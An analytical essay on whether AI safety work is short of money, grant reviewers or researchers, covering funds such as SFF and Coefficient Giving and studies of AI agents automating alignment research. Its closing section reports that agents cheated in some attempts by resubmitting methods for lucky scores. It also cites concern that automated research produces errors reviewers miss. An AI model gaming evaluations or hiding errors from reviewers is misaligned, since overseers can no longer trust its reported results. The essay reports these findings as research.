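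In the two simulations, SecureBio would have received $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million, so the reviewers apparently saw a very good use for a limited sum. METR would have received $990,000 of that later $10 million. The reviewers thought it could use a large amount, but that most of that money would do less good per dollar than the grants just below the cut-off.

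Most of the extra money would have gone to groups that already had a grant. METR received $548,000 in the round, including a matching pledge, and would have received more than three times that in the larger simulation. But the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI does not appear among the round's published grants. It may have been in the position of project C, worth funding but just below the bar, though the fund warned that its published list might be incomplete.

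The $14.22 million is a poor measure of how much the applicants could have used, because the fund capped the simulation at $15 million and some of the curves probably continued beyond that. The estimate is also less reliable after the first $5 million. Tallinn had not said how he would divide further money among the reviewers, so the fund assumed he would keep the same proportions.

The list also doesn't prove that Tallinn ran out of money. He had already given well over the fund's estimate, and he may have preferred to save further money for later. A donor who expects less from future opportunities than he does could reasonably fund projects he passed over.

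The gap was large relative to the round, at about 41 per cent of the sum recommended, but it is less than 1 per cent of the $1.8 billion that funders may spend on AI safety in 2026. Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research alone would have covered it more than twice. Some of the groups have probably found other donors since, as the fund hoped, so the 2025 list is not a reliable measure of how much money they still need.

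### Larger rounds in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. Up to $12 million of that was for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and enhancing human abilities, so the increase for work on existential risk is smaller than the increase in the total.

Mowshowitz reported that more money was available than before and the opportunities were much better. Over 200 applications reached the reviewers even after the speculators filtered them. He would still have been happy to see his choices receive "vastly more money" than the round had. This is one reviewer's judgement of projects he liked, but it fits the 2025 simulation, in which reviewers found uses for almost 50% more money. It also fits the case in which a second project as good as A applies and C stays below the bar despite a bigger budget.

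Lightcone Commons opened in the same year and uses a version of the S-process for many donors at once. At the launch, its founder, Oliver Habryka, expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). The donors' tentative commitments came to about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Lightcone Commons has since settled its first grants. Because Tallinn is the main donor to both programmes, their budgets are not independent sources of money for an applicant.

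The platform is meant to solve a problem that arises only when there is more than one funder. Two donors may both want a project to go ahead, but each would prefer the other to pay, because that leaves more of their own money for causes the other doesn't support. If both hold back, a project can meet each donor's standard for funding and still get nothing.

Lightcone Commons therefore makes donors share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The project gets $150,000, about $67,000 from the first donor and about $83,000 from the second. Donors normally pay for this service and the evaluators' work through a fee of 5 per cent on top of their grants.

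Habryka also dropped the automatic advantage for matching pledges. Evaluators can still consider a pledge, but they have to judge for themselves whether it would bring in new money.

### Acceptance rates in open calls

The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4 per cent of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 50 per cent of the applications that its staff did not reject at first glance, which implies that staff rejected about a quarter of all applications at that stage.

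*ACX Grants*, Scott Alexander's open call, was much more selective and covers many causes besides existential risk. In 2025 it funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6.4 per cent, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Alexander told the other 612 applicants that many of their ideas were great. He had turned some down because he lacked the money, and others because he could not study them closely enough or had a conflict of interest.

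An acceptance rate depends on who applies as well as on the fund's standard, so the difference between 37 and 6 per cent does not show that ACX Grants had the higher standard. Suppose a fund receives 100 applications and pays for the best 40. If another 540 people apply with weak proposals, the same 40 projects get the money, but the acceptance rate falls from 40 to about 6 per cent. A popular blog that invites ideas of every kind is likely to attract more unsuitable proposals than a specialised fund.

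The fate of proposals that have passed review is better evidence of a shortage. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants its reviewers had judged good enough to fund, only because it was unsure how much money it would have. Applicants did not necessarily know about the hold. One person reported speaking to an applicant who had not heard about it and suspected that it had affected their application.

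The Long-Term Future Fund reconsidered its bar again in early 2025. By then, it thought there were many more good projects to support, while money for them had become scarcer and came with more restrictions. It kept a fast track for urgent applications but expected to set a much higher bar for them, so a proposal that would pass in the normal round could fail on the fast track.

The Long-Term Future Fund has since announced that it is closing. EA Funds, which ran it, is replacing it with a fund for early-stage projects on the effects of advanced AI. The new fund has about $1 million, and its staff believe they could give out several times as much. They have an interest in saying this because they are asking for donations, but their estimate is plausible given that the old fund gave out $12 million in sixteen months.

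### Requested, recommended and usable money

People who describe a shortage often compare a fund's budget with the total that applicants asked for. In the example with three projects, applicants asked for $14 million and the budget is $5 million, a gap of $9 million. But if the funder values saved money at 2 points per dollar, its reviewers would recommend only $9 million in grants, which leaves $4 million of recommended work unfunded. The other $5 million in requests would fall below the bar even if the funder were much richer.

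In public science funding, the total value of rejected applications can be much larger than the value of those rejected only for lack of money. Austria's main funder of basic research, the FWF, received about 3,100 applications in 2025 requesting more than €1.5 billion and approved 24 per cent of them, according to its *High demand for research funding continues* (2026). If it approved a similar share of the money, it turned down more than €1.1 billion. The FWF estimates that the excellent research it cannot afford comes to around €60 million a year, about a twentieth of that amount.

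The FWF's figure depends on its own standard of excellence, and a looser standard would produce a larger gap. Still, by the FWF's own estimate, counting every euro it declined to grant as a missed opportunity would overstate the gap about twentyfold.

Adding up requests across funders also overstates the need, because many groups apply to several funders for the same work. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. A project that asks three funders for $200,000 each may need only $200,000, but its requests add up to $600,000.

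An organisation's room for more funding, the amount it could use well, can be higher or lower than its request. It may ask for less than it could use because it doubts that anyone would give more, or for more in the hope of getting at least part of the request. It may also be unable to grow as fast as its budget would allow.

Balsa Research, which campaigns against the Jones Act and does not work on existential risk, gave an unusually clear account of how much money it could use. It typically raises about $100,000 a year. According to Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, it wants $250,000 for the next year to continue much as it is and hire an editor, and $650,000 to add more staff. Its leaders think $650,000 would let it grow about as fast as is realistic in twelve months. If a donor offered $2 million, Balsa would have to save most of it or grow faster than it considers sensible.

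Balsa's figure and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list are both judgements, the first by people who want donations and the second by twelve reviewers working from written applications. The list is more independent, but it can include only projects that applied and that someone had time to assess.

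## How many proposals grantmakers can review

### What a grant investigation involves

Reading an application is a small part of assessing it. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. An investigator first talks to a possible recipient and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If those colleagues are interested, the investigator studies the plan, its likely problems and what the recipient would do with grants of different sizes. The investigator then writes a longer case, which Coefficient's leaders approve or reject. An outside partner does the legal checks and pays the grant. After that, the investigator usually asks for updates about every six months.

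The investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex grants take four to six months. Approval adds a week or two, and in 2024 the median American non-profit received its money 22 days later. An American charity with a simple proposal could expect the whole process to take two to four months. Over 99.5 per cent of the grants that Coefficient's leaders approved were paid, so proposals that fail almost always fail before approval, while applicants are competing for an investigator's time.

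All this assumes that a proposal already exists. Passive grantmaking means judging the applications that arrive, while in active grantmaking, staff look for a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and find someone to run it. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient, described the difference in April 2026. Before an active grant can be made, someone has to read widely, talk to researchers and officials, decide which problem matters most and persuade a capable person to take it on.

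Active grantmaking takes more staff time per dollar because the funder does work that an applicant would otherwise do. Some searches for a founder fail, and the hours spent on them lead to no grant. New organisations also have few staff, so their first grants are often small. Coefficient's first grant to what became MATS, in 2019, was $250,000 for a student side project with five participants. MATS now trains about 100 people at a time, several times a year, and renewing a grant to an organisation of that size takes far less work per dollar.

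### The case that reviewers are scarce

Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He called this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. The 2026 directory of AI safety funders lists about 109 staff, 70 of them at Coefficient, but this probably includes people who don't investigate grants.

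If 30 to 60 people allocated the $550 million given in 2025, each was responsible for $9–18 million on average. If the same number allocate $1.8 billion in 2026, that will rise to $30–60 million. Staff numbers have grown more slowly than the money. Hazell found that Coefficient's programme staff multiplied by 2 to 2.5 in the three years to the end of 2025, or grew by about 26 to 36 per cent a year.

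Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay proposals that might have met its funding bar, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly. Coefficient also closed its open call for AI governance proposals to free staff for active grantmaking. A high ratio of dollars to grantmakers is weaker evidence that grantmakers are short of time, because a single large grant can account for one grantmaker's whole share of the money.

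Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) wrote in May that Coefficient would rather have had enough staff for both. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient often hired fewer people than it had planned to, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

Muehlhauser and Hazell had a reason to stress the shortage, because both were recruiting. Muehlhauser's post was a job advertisement, and Hazell, who was about to join another funder, the Astralis Foundation, urged his readers to consider becoming grantmakers. Closing the open call is stronger evidence than their predictions, since a funder with reviewers to spare would have had little reason to do it. Hazell's account of neglected proposals is first-hand, but nobody can say how many would have passed an investigation, because they were never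 investigated.

A new hire may also add less than the $30 million, because a colleague might have renewed the same grants anyway. Muehlhauser considers that unusual, but he also wrote that Coefficient can hire only so many early-career staff before it needs more managers, and all of their proposals need approval from the same few leaders. An eleventh reviewer may therefore add less than the tenth did.

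Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants, doubted that the field needs many more grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 people fund them, which is 28 workers per grantmaker, or about three organisations if the average one has ten staff. He expected one grantmaker to be able to handle many more than that. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the estimate of 1,400 was probably too low and that it left out people who would join the field if someone funded them. Finding those people was one of the team's priorities. Abramovitch was not convinced, and argued that if money is plentiful, some grantmakers should perhaps leave to do the work themselves.

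### Alexander's objection and Muehlhauser's reply

In his reply to Muehlhauser, Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million in ways that Coefficient itself would consider worthwhile: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He offered the list as a quick proof of concept. Palisade and Apollo study risks from AI systems, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI.

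Alexander then pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recruits temporary reviewers, sometimes including him. They study applicants for a month or two and direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if grantmaking is too hard for temporary reviewers, SFF does more harm than good and should stop. He couldn't see how SFF could be worthwhile while Coefficient was begging for grantmakers and all these groups still needed money.

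Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient rates highly might still have a funding gap:

- The group wants to depend less on Coefficient, and money from other donors is scarcer.
- More money would do good, but too little per dollar to meet Coefficient's funding bar.
- The group became able to use more money only recently, and Coefficient can't afford to check such claims every few months.
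- The group is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion, and no one is free to do it.

More staff would let Coefficient check recent claims and finish the renewals sooner, but wouldn't help a group that wants other donors or one whose plans fall below the bar. Muehlhauser did not say which reason applied to which of the five groups, so his answer doesn't show how much of the $50 million gap comes from a lack of reviewers. He added that some of Alexander's information might be out of date, because a group could have just won a large grant. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

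Muehlhauser guessed that many SFF recipients were groups Coefficient already supported, and that they had funding gaps for the same four reasons. He knew something unfavourable about a few recipients and wondered whether reviewers with more time would still have funded them. He also expected his team to spend most of the staff time it gained on strategy and active grantmaking, whereas nearly all of SFF's grants respond to applications.

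This is a good answer to Alexander's dilemma, because a temporary reviewer can judge METR's application without being able to start a new METR. Such judgements can also be quick. SFF asked its twelve reviewers in 2025 for about 30 hours each, and they recommended $34.33 million, or about $95,000 per hour. Even if they worked three times as long, the figure would be about $32,000 per hour. A Coefficient hire who directs $30 million in a year of 1,800 hours directs about $17,000 per hour. The comparison slightly favours SFF, because it leaves out the hours of the people who first filtered the applications.

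It is less clear why a funder short of staff time would pass over such quick grants. Suppose a saved dollar is worth 2 points of good, and staff can spend either 40 hours on an extra $10 million for a well-known group or 400 hours on starting a new group with $5 million. If the new group does 6 points of good per dollar, it beats saving by 4 points per dollar, or 20 million points in total and 50,000 per hour of staff time.

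The value of the quick grant depends on how far it clears the bar. At 2.1 points per dollar, it beats saving the money by only 1 million points, or 25,000 points per hour, so the staff should start the new group first. At 3 points per dollar, it beats saving by 250,000 points per hour, so they should make the quick grant first. The two options are equally good at 2.2 points per dollar.

The hours in this example are invented, but the pattern holds whenever quick grants take much less time than others. Muehlhauser's priorities make sense if Coefficient thinks another $10 million for each of Alexander's five would barely meet its bar. If so, he and Alexander disagree more about how much good the extra money would do than about reviewers.

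### How a backlog grows

Suppose a funder has four reviewers who each spend 100 hours a month on applications, and each application takes one reviewer 20 hours. Together they can review 20 applications a month. If 30 arrive each month, the backlog grows by ten a month.

| Months since the increase | Applications waiting | Wait for a new applicant |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 30 | 1.5 months |
| 6 | 60 | 3 months |
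| 12 | 120 | 6 months |

If the funder hires two more reviewers after a year, the backlog stops growing but stays at 120 applications, and a new applicant waits four months. With a seventh reviewer, the team finishes 35 applications a month and needs two years to clear the backlog.

Increases of this size are common. SFF's reviewers had about 120 proposals in 2025 and about 200 in 2026. Applications to twelve research funders around the world rose by an average of 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). The Long-Term Future Fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. It usually replied within a month, but *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) says a small number of applicants waited a very long time and the fund could not reliably answer urgent requests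 in time. An applicant who can't wait may take a safer job, and the project is lost even if the reviewers would have approved it.

The funder could also spend less time on each application. Suppose half of the 30 monthly applications are strong, and reviewers judge an application correctly 90 per cent of the time after 20 hours and 80 per cent after 10 hours. With 20-hour reviews, the team reads 20 applications a month and funds nine strong projects and one weak one. With 10-hour reviews, it reads all 30, funds twelve strong projects and three weak ones, and has 100 hours left for the backlog.

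The short reviews add three strong grants and two weak ones. That is worthwhile unless a weak grant loses more than 1.5 times what a strong grant gains. But if only a tenth of the applications are strong, short reviews add 0.6 strong grants and 3.6 weak ones a month, which is worthwhile only if a weak grant loses less than a sixth of what a strong one gains. A funder whose open call attracts many poor proposals therefore has more reason to review carefully, even though it also has more to read.

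Some grants do harm beyond wasting money. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight. If a project could speed up a danger or damage the field's reputation, funding it by mistake can easily do more harm than a good grant does good. Another commenter asked why Coefficient didn't review proposals less rigorously. Hazell answered in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier.

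A reviewer in SFF's 2026 round complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the fund had asked them to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each one, which allows 18 to 24 seconds for each. The reviewer thought they had not read any application in full, and said that reviewers often relied on AI summaries. SFF replied that it had required reviewers to form an opinion on only 50 of the proposals and skim the rest. Even so, 30 hours allows at most 36 minutes for each of the 50. Mowshowitz, who already knew many of the applicants, still felt "starved for time".

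More reviewers would help much less with nuclear risk, where money is scarcer. Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that a group of donors received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and made 12 grants worth $5.44 million. That is about 92 applications for every million dollars, compared with three or four in SFF's 2025 round. Even if the donors had reviewed every application perfectly and immediately, they would have turned down nearly all of them.

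### Ways to review more with the same staff

The simplest way for grantmakers to handle more proposals is to ask for short applications first, then request full proposals from the most promising applicants. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received over 800 applications for its first round of alignment grants, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60. If a first look takes one hour and a full review takes 20, this approach needs about 2,800 hours, while full reviews of all 800 would need 16,000. But some good projects with poor short applications never get a full review.

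A large funder can also make fewer, larger grants. A three-year grant of $3 million needs one investigation instead of the three needed for one-year grants of $1 million each. By the directory's figures, Coefficient's public AI grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million and Manifund's about $26,000. At Manifund's average, Coefficient would have to make about 39,000 grants to give away $1 billion. But larger and longer renewals favour groups that already have grants, and they give the funder fewer chances to stop paying if the work goes badly.

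Small projects then need someone else to judge them. In regranting, a funder gives a budget to another person or organisation, who chooses the final recipients. *Questions we ask ourselves making grant*, which Coefficient published under its old name, Open Philanthropy, describes the reasoning. Instead of making five small grants for similar work in five states, Coefficient would look for an organisation that knew the work and give it one large grant. There may be just as much judging to do, but people with more local knowledge do it, and the large funder loses some control.

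Regranting is also quick. *Find funding fast* (2026), by Austin Chen of Manifund, describes a programme run by Leo Gao, who had already made ten grants of $10,000, mainly for technical safety work. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) announces another new scheme, which publishes most applications and lets the people who write the best comments on them give away a total of $100,000. This could help funders find good judges of proposals they don't already know, though applicants with sensitive plans may prefer not to take part.

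SFF's speculation grants shorten the wait for a decision. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 speculators with a combined budget of around $20 million, who can decide in as little as a week. SFF later replenishes each speculator's budget according to how much reviewers like the grants. In the fund's example, a speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant that the reviewers like, and ends up with $249,000. Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026.

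The amount of reviewing stays the same, though. Speculators also have a reason to choose projects that later reviewers will like, and these may not be the projects that most need a bold early supporter.

Temporary reviewers add hours, and they may also add knowledge that full-time grantmakers lack. Caleb Parikh, the last head of the Long-Term Future Fund, explained in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that the fund had relied mainly on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. He did not think a lack of reviewing hours was the main obstacle to spending billions well. He was more concerned with the field's ability to notice important things that others had missed, and thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop that skill.

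One drawback is a lack of continuity. SFF's critic pointed out that nobody there follows an applicant from year to year and that most reviewers are new to the job. The critic also pointed out that applicants wait five months from the deadline for a decision. Reviewing also takes time that reviewers could spend on research or policy.

Many of SFF's problems come from asking every reviewer to look at every proposal. Habryka set up a pooled system, *Lightcone Commons*, in which a screening team reads and labels each application and evaluators can skip subjects they don't know. He asks evaluators for at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each quarterly round, so a full first year takes at least 120 to 170 hours. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, so one who directs $2 million in a year would earn $40,000. This should make it easier to recruit people who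 have other work.

However, some of the new programmes' reviewers also assess grants elsewhere. Mowshowitz reviews for SFF, makes speculation grants and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Habryka also makes speculation grants, and Abramovitch is one of three Manifund regrantors reviewing for the million-dollar round. Adding up each programme's reviewers would therefore overstate how many people are available.

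AI can do some of the early sorting. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test in which AI programs analysed more than 70 short proposals and ranked them using over a thousand pairwise comparisons. This took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual human reviewers. In an earlier test on past applications, the system did about as well as those reviewers at picking the proposals the organisation went on to fund, though this is a limited measure of accuracy.

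AI screening saves little compared with the cost of a full investigation. Stanford's reviewers cost only about $43 per proposal, and human experts still review the 15 or so proposals that reach the shortlist. Spain's La Caixa Foundation used AI to reject about one in six applications to a biomedical call, and two people checked each rejection, according to Science|Business' *Risks and benefits AI screening research grant proposals*. Rejecting that share can save at most about a sixth of the reviewing.

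Applicants use AI too. The study that produced the 57 per cent figure could not show that AI had caused the rise, but it also found that the share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20 per cent in 2018 to 5 per cent in 2025, as Times Higher Education reported. If that continues, a system that removes weak applications will barely reduce the number left to review, and the remaining ones will be harder to tell apart.

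## Whether there are people and projects to spend the money on

A funder's quick decision helps an applicant only if the applicant can find people to do the work. In AI safety, senior researchers who can supervise others seem to be the hardest to find.

### Which people are scarce

The best account of this shortage comes from the 23 interviews by MATS Research. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even if the organisation could pay for more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision. They also give more weight to the word of a colleague who has worked with a candidate than to degrees, interviews or publications, so capable but unknown newcomers are at a disadvantage.

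Some large organisations could have supervised more staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. In policy work, the main shortage was of people with experience inside government, who know how agencies and legislatures make decisions.

MATS summarised impressions rather than measurements, and it spoke to few people in policy. It also depends on donations, but its main finding runs partly against its own interest, because the juniors it trains are less useful to the field if nobody has time to supervise them.

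The supply of junior researchers is growing fast. More than 20 fellowships, which are short training programmes, prepare people for research, and their organisers expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. That is more than the 1,400 people Abramovitch estimates are in the whole field, though that estimate may be too low. Many fellows attend several programmes in a row, so the number of different people is smaller. Even if only 1,200 of them look for research jobs, and each senior researcher can supervise three, they need 400 senior researchers who supervise no one else.

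About seven fellowships, with around 300 places in total, prepare people for roles other than research, such as managing programmes, running operations or communicating research. The imbalance with research fellowships does not prove a shortage of people for these roles, because researchers already outnumber other staff by roughly ten to one. Hiring results are better evidence. An advertisement for a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for another role may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer meet the core requirements. These figures are rough and come from people who were launching a training programme for non-research roles.

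Job requirements also explain part of the shortage. Employers usually want programme managers who know AI safety well and care about it, which rules out most experienced managers. They are more willing to hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field.

There is much less evidence on founders. As of April 2026, nobody had published a reliable count of new AI safety organisations, or data showing that incubators for them lacked good candidates. A shortage of leaders can also stay hidden, because a researcher may take over an organisation out of duty when nobody else is available. There was also almost no recent public information about hiring at policy organisations. Much of what is public comes from MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, so it may reflect what a few well-placed people see.

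### How far money helps, and how soon

Suppose an organisation has five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. It has room for 15 juniors, and doubling its budget would not let it take on more. If a third of the juniors learn to supervise within three years, the organisation will then have ten seniors and room for 30 juniors. It needs money to pay everyone in the meantime, but more money would not make the juniors learn much faster. Three years may be too long for a donor who expects the decisive period for AI risk to come sooner.

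Research managers could help more quickly. They don't need to be outstanding researchers, and they can take over planning, feedback and staff problems. If their help lets each of the five seniors guide five juniors, the organisation has room for 25 juniors within months.

Money can also pay for better ways to choose staff. Some of the people MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which would let an organisation try out four or five times as many candidates as a longer fellowship. A month is long enough to see whether someone works well in a team, but probably too short to show whether they can choose good research questions alone, since interviewees often found this unclear even after three months.

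Higher pay does not always attract people, even when an organization can afford to match it for existing staff. A few people have reportedly offered leading computer scientists more than $500,000 a year, but academics often refused because they were used to such offers and preferred their present work. For an experienced business manager, the larger obstacle may be the time it takes to learn the field and meet the people in it, which a funder can pay for. The Generator Residency planned to train 15 to 30 people for three months from June 2026, and hoped to place most of those who wanted jobs within a year of finishing. On that schedule, some might not start work until the summer of 2027.

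Grants for computing let independent researchers run larger experiments straight away. A shared computing cluster could also give trainees practice with the large codebases that AI companies use. But outsiders cannot study how engineers build safety methods into a company's own products, and MATS found that companies mostly fill those engineering jobs from their existing staff.

Funders can pay people to look for founders, and can offer a founder several years' salary to make the risk easier to accept. Without data on how many suitable people would come forward, nobody can say how many more organisations a larger budget would produce.

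### Short of money and people at once

Suppose a group wants to start a team that would cost $1 million a year: $300,000 for a senior lead, $600,000 for four juniors and $100,000 for computing. It has neither the money nor a lead. If a donor gives it $1 million, the juniors will have no supervisor. If a suitable lead offers to join, the group can't pay the salary. If someone asked the group whether an extra $1 million would help, and then whether an extra candidate would, it could truthfully answer no to both, even though the two together would give it a working team.

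Shortages of money and people can also prolong each other. An experienced researcher with a secure job has little reason to leave it for a post with one year of funding, and a funder hesitates to pay for a team with no leader. The funder could promise three years of money on condition that the group recruits a suitable leader. That would give candidates some security, and the funder would keep the money if the search failed.

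### Yudkowsky's argument that money would buy noise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks there is a more basic problem than a lack of staff in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue their designers' aims. In a 2021 online chat with invited participants, he said that more money "just produces more low-quality work", according to the transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*.

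He argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, because this brings them publications and grants. In his view, the most important problems concern AI far more capable than people, and anyone who tries to solve them will probably fail. He also wrote that the field has no "recognition function", meaning a way to tell real progress from work that only looks like progress. He concluded that funders therefore reward the appearance of success, and that a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise". MIRI's revised version of *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, still includes the claim.

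Yudkowsky doesn't think funders can avoid this by paying famous scientists $5 million each. These scientists usually made their names in fields where people quickly learn from results who is right, and they may do worse without that feedback. They would not know what the real difficulties were, and funders could not tell whether the scientists had found them.

Even if funders could not recognise good work, more money could still be useful. If a tenth of all projects were good and funders chose at random, a tenth of any additional money would still pay for good projects. To reach his conclusion, Yudkowsky must also assume that few additional people could do good work at any price, and that bad work does harm by hiding good work.

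For example, suppose $100 million pays for 100 projects, of which ten are good. If $1 billion pays for 1,000 projects but only five more people can do good work, the extra $900 million adds five good projects, for a total of 15. An expert with time to read about 100 projects would find all ten good ones in the first case, but only one or two in the second if they chose projects at random.

Yudkowsky saw slightly more hope in a credible promise to pay large sums for good work after it is done. Funders would then not have to predict who will succeed. But someone would still have to judge the work, so the promise helps only if good results are easier to recognise than good proposals.

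He wrote that he could recognise good work, but that funders could not unless he watched over them. He also wrote that he lacked the stamina to do so and did not know how to teach the skill. If he is right, the scarcest people are those who can judge the work, and spending money cannot produce more of them. But readers with no independent reason to trust his judgement over that of other researchers have little reason to accept his claim that most of their work is noise.

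Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that many projects avoid the key difficulties and that researchers drift towards whatever is easiest to study, but not that the field can learn little before the first attempt that really matters. He argued that researchers can build small models of alignment failures, test possible remedies and set standards for understanding AI systems that current methods do not meet. He also argued that checking an answer is much easier than finding it in almost every area of research and development. He was responding to the claim that people could not check proposals from AI systems, but the point applies to funders too. A grantmaker who could not invent a method may still be able to tell whether it works, or hire someone who can.

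Christiano accepted that companies can build useful products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not necessarily expose a bad theory. Some of the most general questions therefore depend more on careful reasoning than on experiments. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for these questions. It is much weaker for tests of whether today's models deceive their users, and it gives no reason to think that money for pandemic detection or arms control talks would fund useless work.

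Funders may spend $1.8 billion on AI safety in 2026, which is something like the experiment he described. The result may not settle the dispute, because people who disagree about what counts as progress will also disagree about what the money achieved.

### AI agents as researchers

If AI agents can do research, a funder can buy labour by paying for computing, without waiting years for new researchers to be trained. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working at Anthropic, wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that they had far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. They asked nine agents to find ways of training a strong AI model using only a weaker model's supervision. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents had closed 97 per cent of the gap to a model trained on correct answers. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, according to Anthropic's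 *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

A larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours, sharing their results as they went. Each test allowed about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the trained model's performance at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

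The agents tried to raise scores on three to five public tests of each behaviour. If 1 is a perfect score, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on a test is

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 has made 60 per cent of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Shares of 60 and 15 per cent on two tests combine to 30 per cent, below the ordinary average of 37.5. If a method brings no improvement on one of the tests, its overall score is zero.

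According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents achieved 26 to 96 per cent of the possible improvement, depending on the behaviour. The leading methods also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It achieved 65 per cent of the possible improvement, close to the 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

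Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea for each. But the humans had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents averaged 85 per cent and the human proposals 20 per cent, though the agents' best method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human one. The study shows that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but not how they would compare with researchers who had the same chance to experiment.

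More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea in 30 further runs did no better than agents that chose their own direction. For problems of this kind, a funder may not need a senior researcher to set the direction.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours each cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher earned in an eight-hour day. The $4 excludes the chips used for training, and someone also had to build and check the tests.

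### Whether computing could make money scarce again

These costs suggest that a large budget could buy a lot of research. *There should be USD100M grants to automate AI safety*, a 2026 proposal by a member of Apollo Research, urges funders to offer grants of $100 million or more for computing and AI labour. At $22 an hour, $100 million buys about 4.5 million agent-hours, as many hours as 2,500 people work in a year. The proposal also suggests that funders aim to spend $1–50 billion a year on AI safety within two or three years. Apollo could benefit from such grants because it is developing a product based on the kind of monitoring research they might support.

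How much of this money researchers could use depends on how much checking their results need. If a research lead can define and check one $10,000 project a week, the lead can use $500,000 a year. With reliable automatic tests, the same person might oversee 20 projects a week and use $10 million a year. A shortage of leads would then matter much less, and money could become the limiting factor.

Harder problems would also make each experiment more expensive. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when AI systems work on a task for days. A test that needs 100 chips for a week uses 33,600 times as much computing as their half-hour runs on one chip. Researchers who could propose hundreds of such tests would quickly run out of money.

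Chen and colleagues studied behaviours that public tests or automated audits can measure, and they warn that the results may not carry over to more open-ended research. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and the methods may have damaged abilities the researchers did not measure. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a lucky score. None of the final methods came from cheating, but these agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating.

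Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many important research tasks have no clear test and that people judge the results badly. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry, and automation could make the problem worse. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes.

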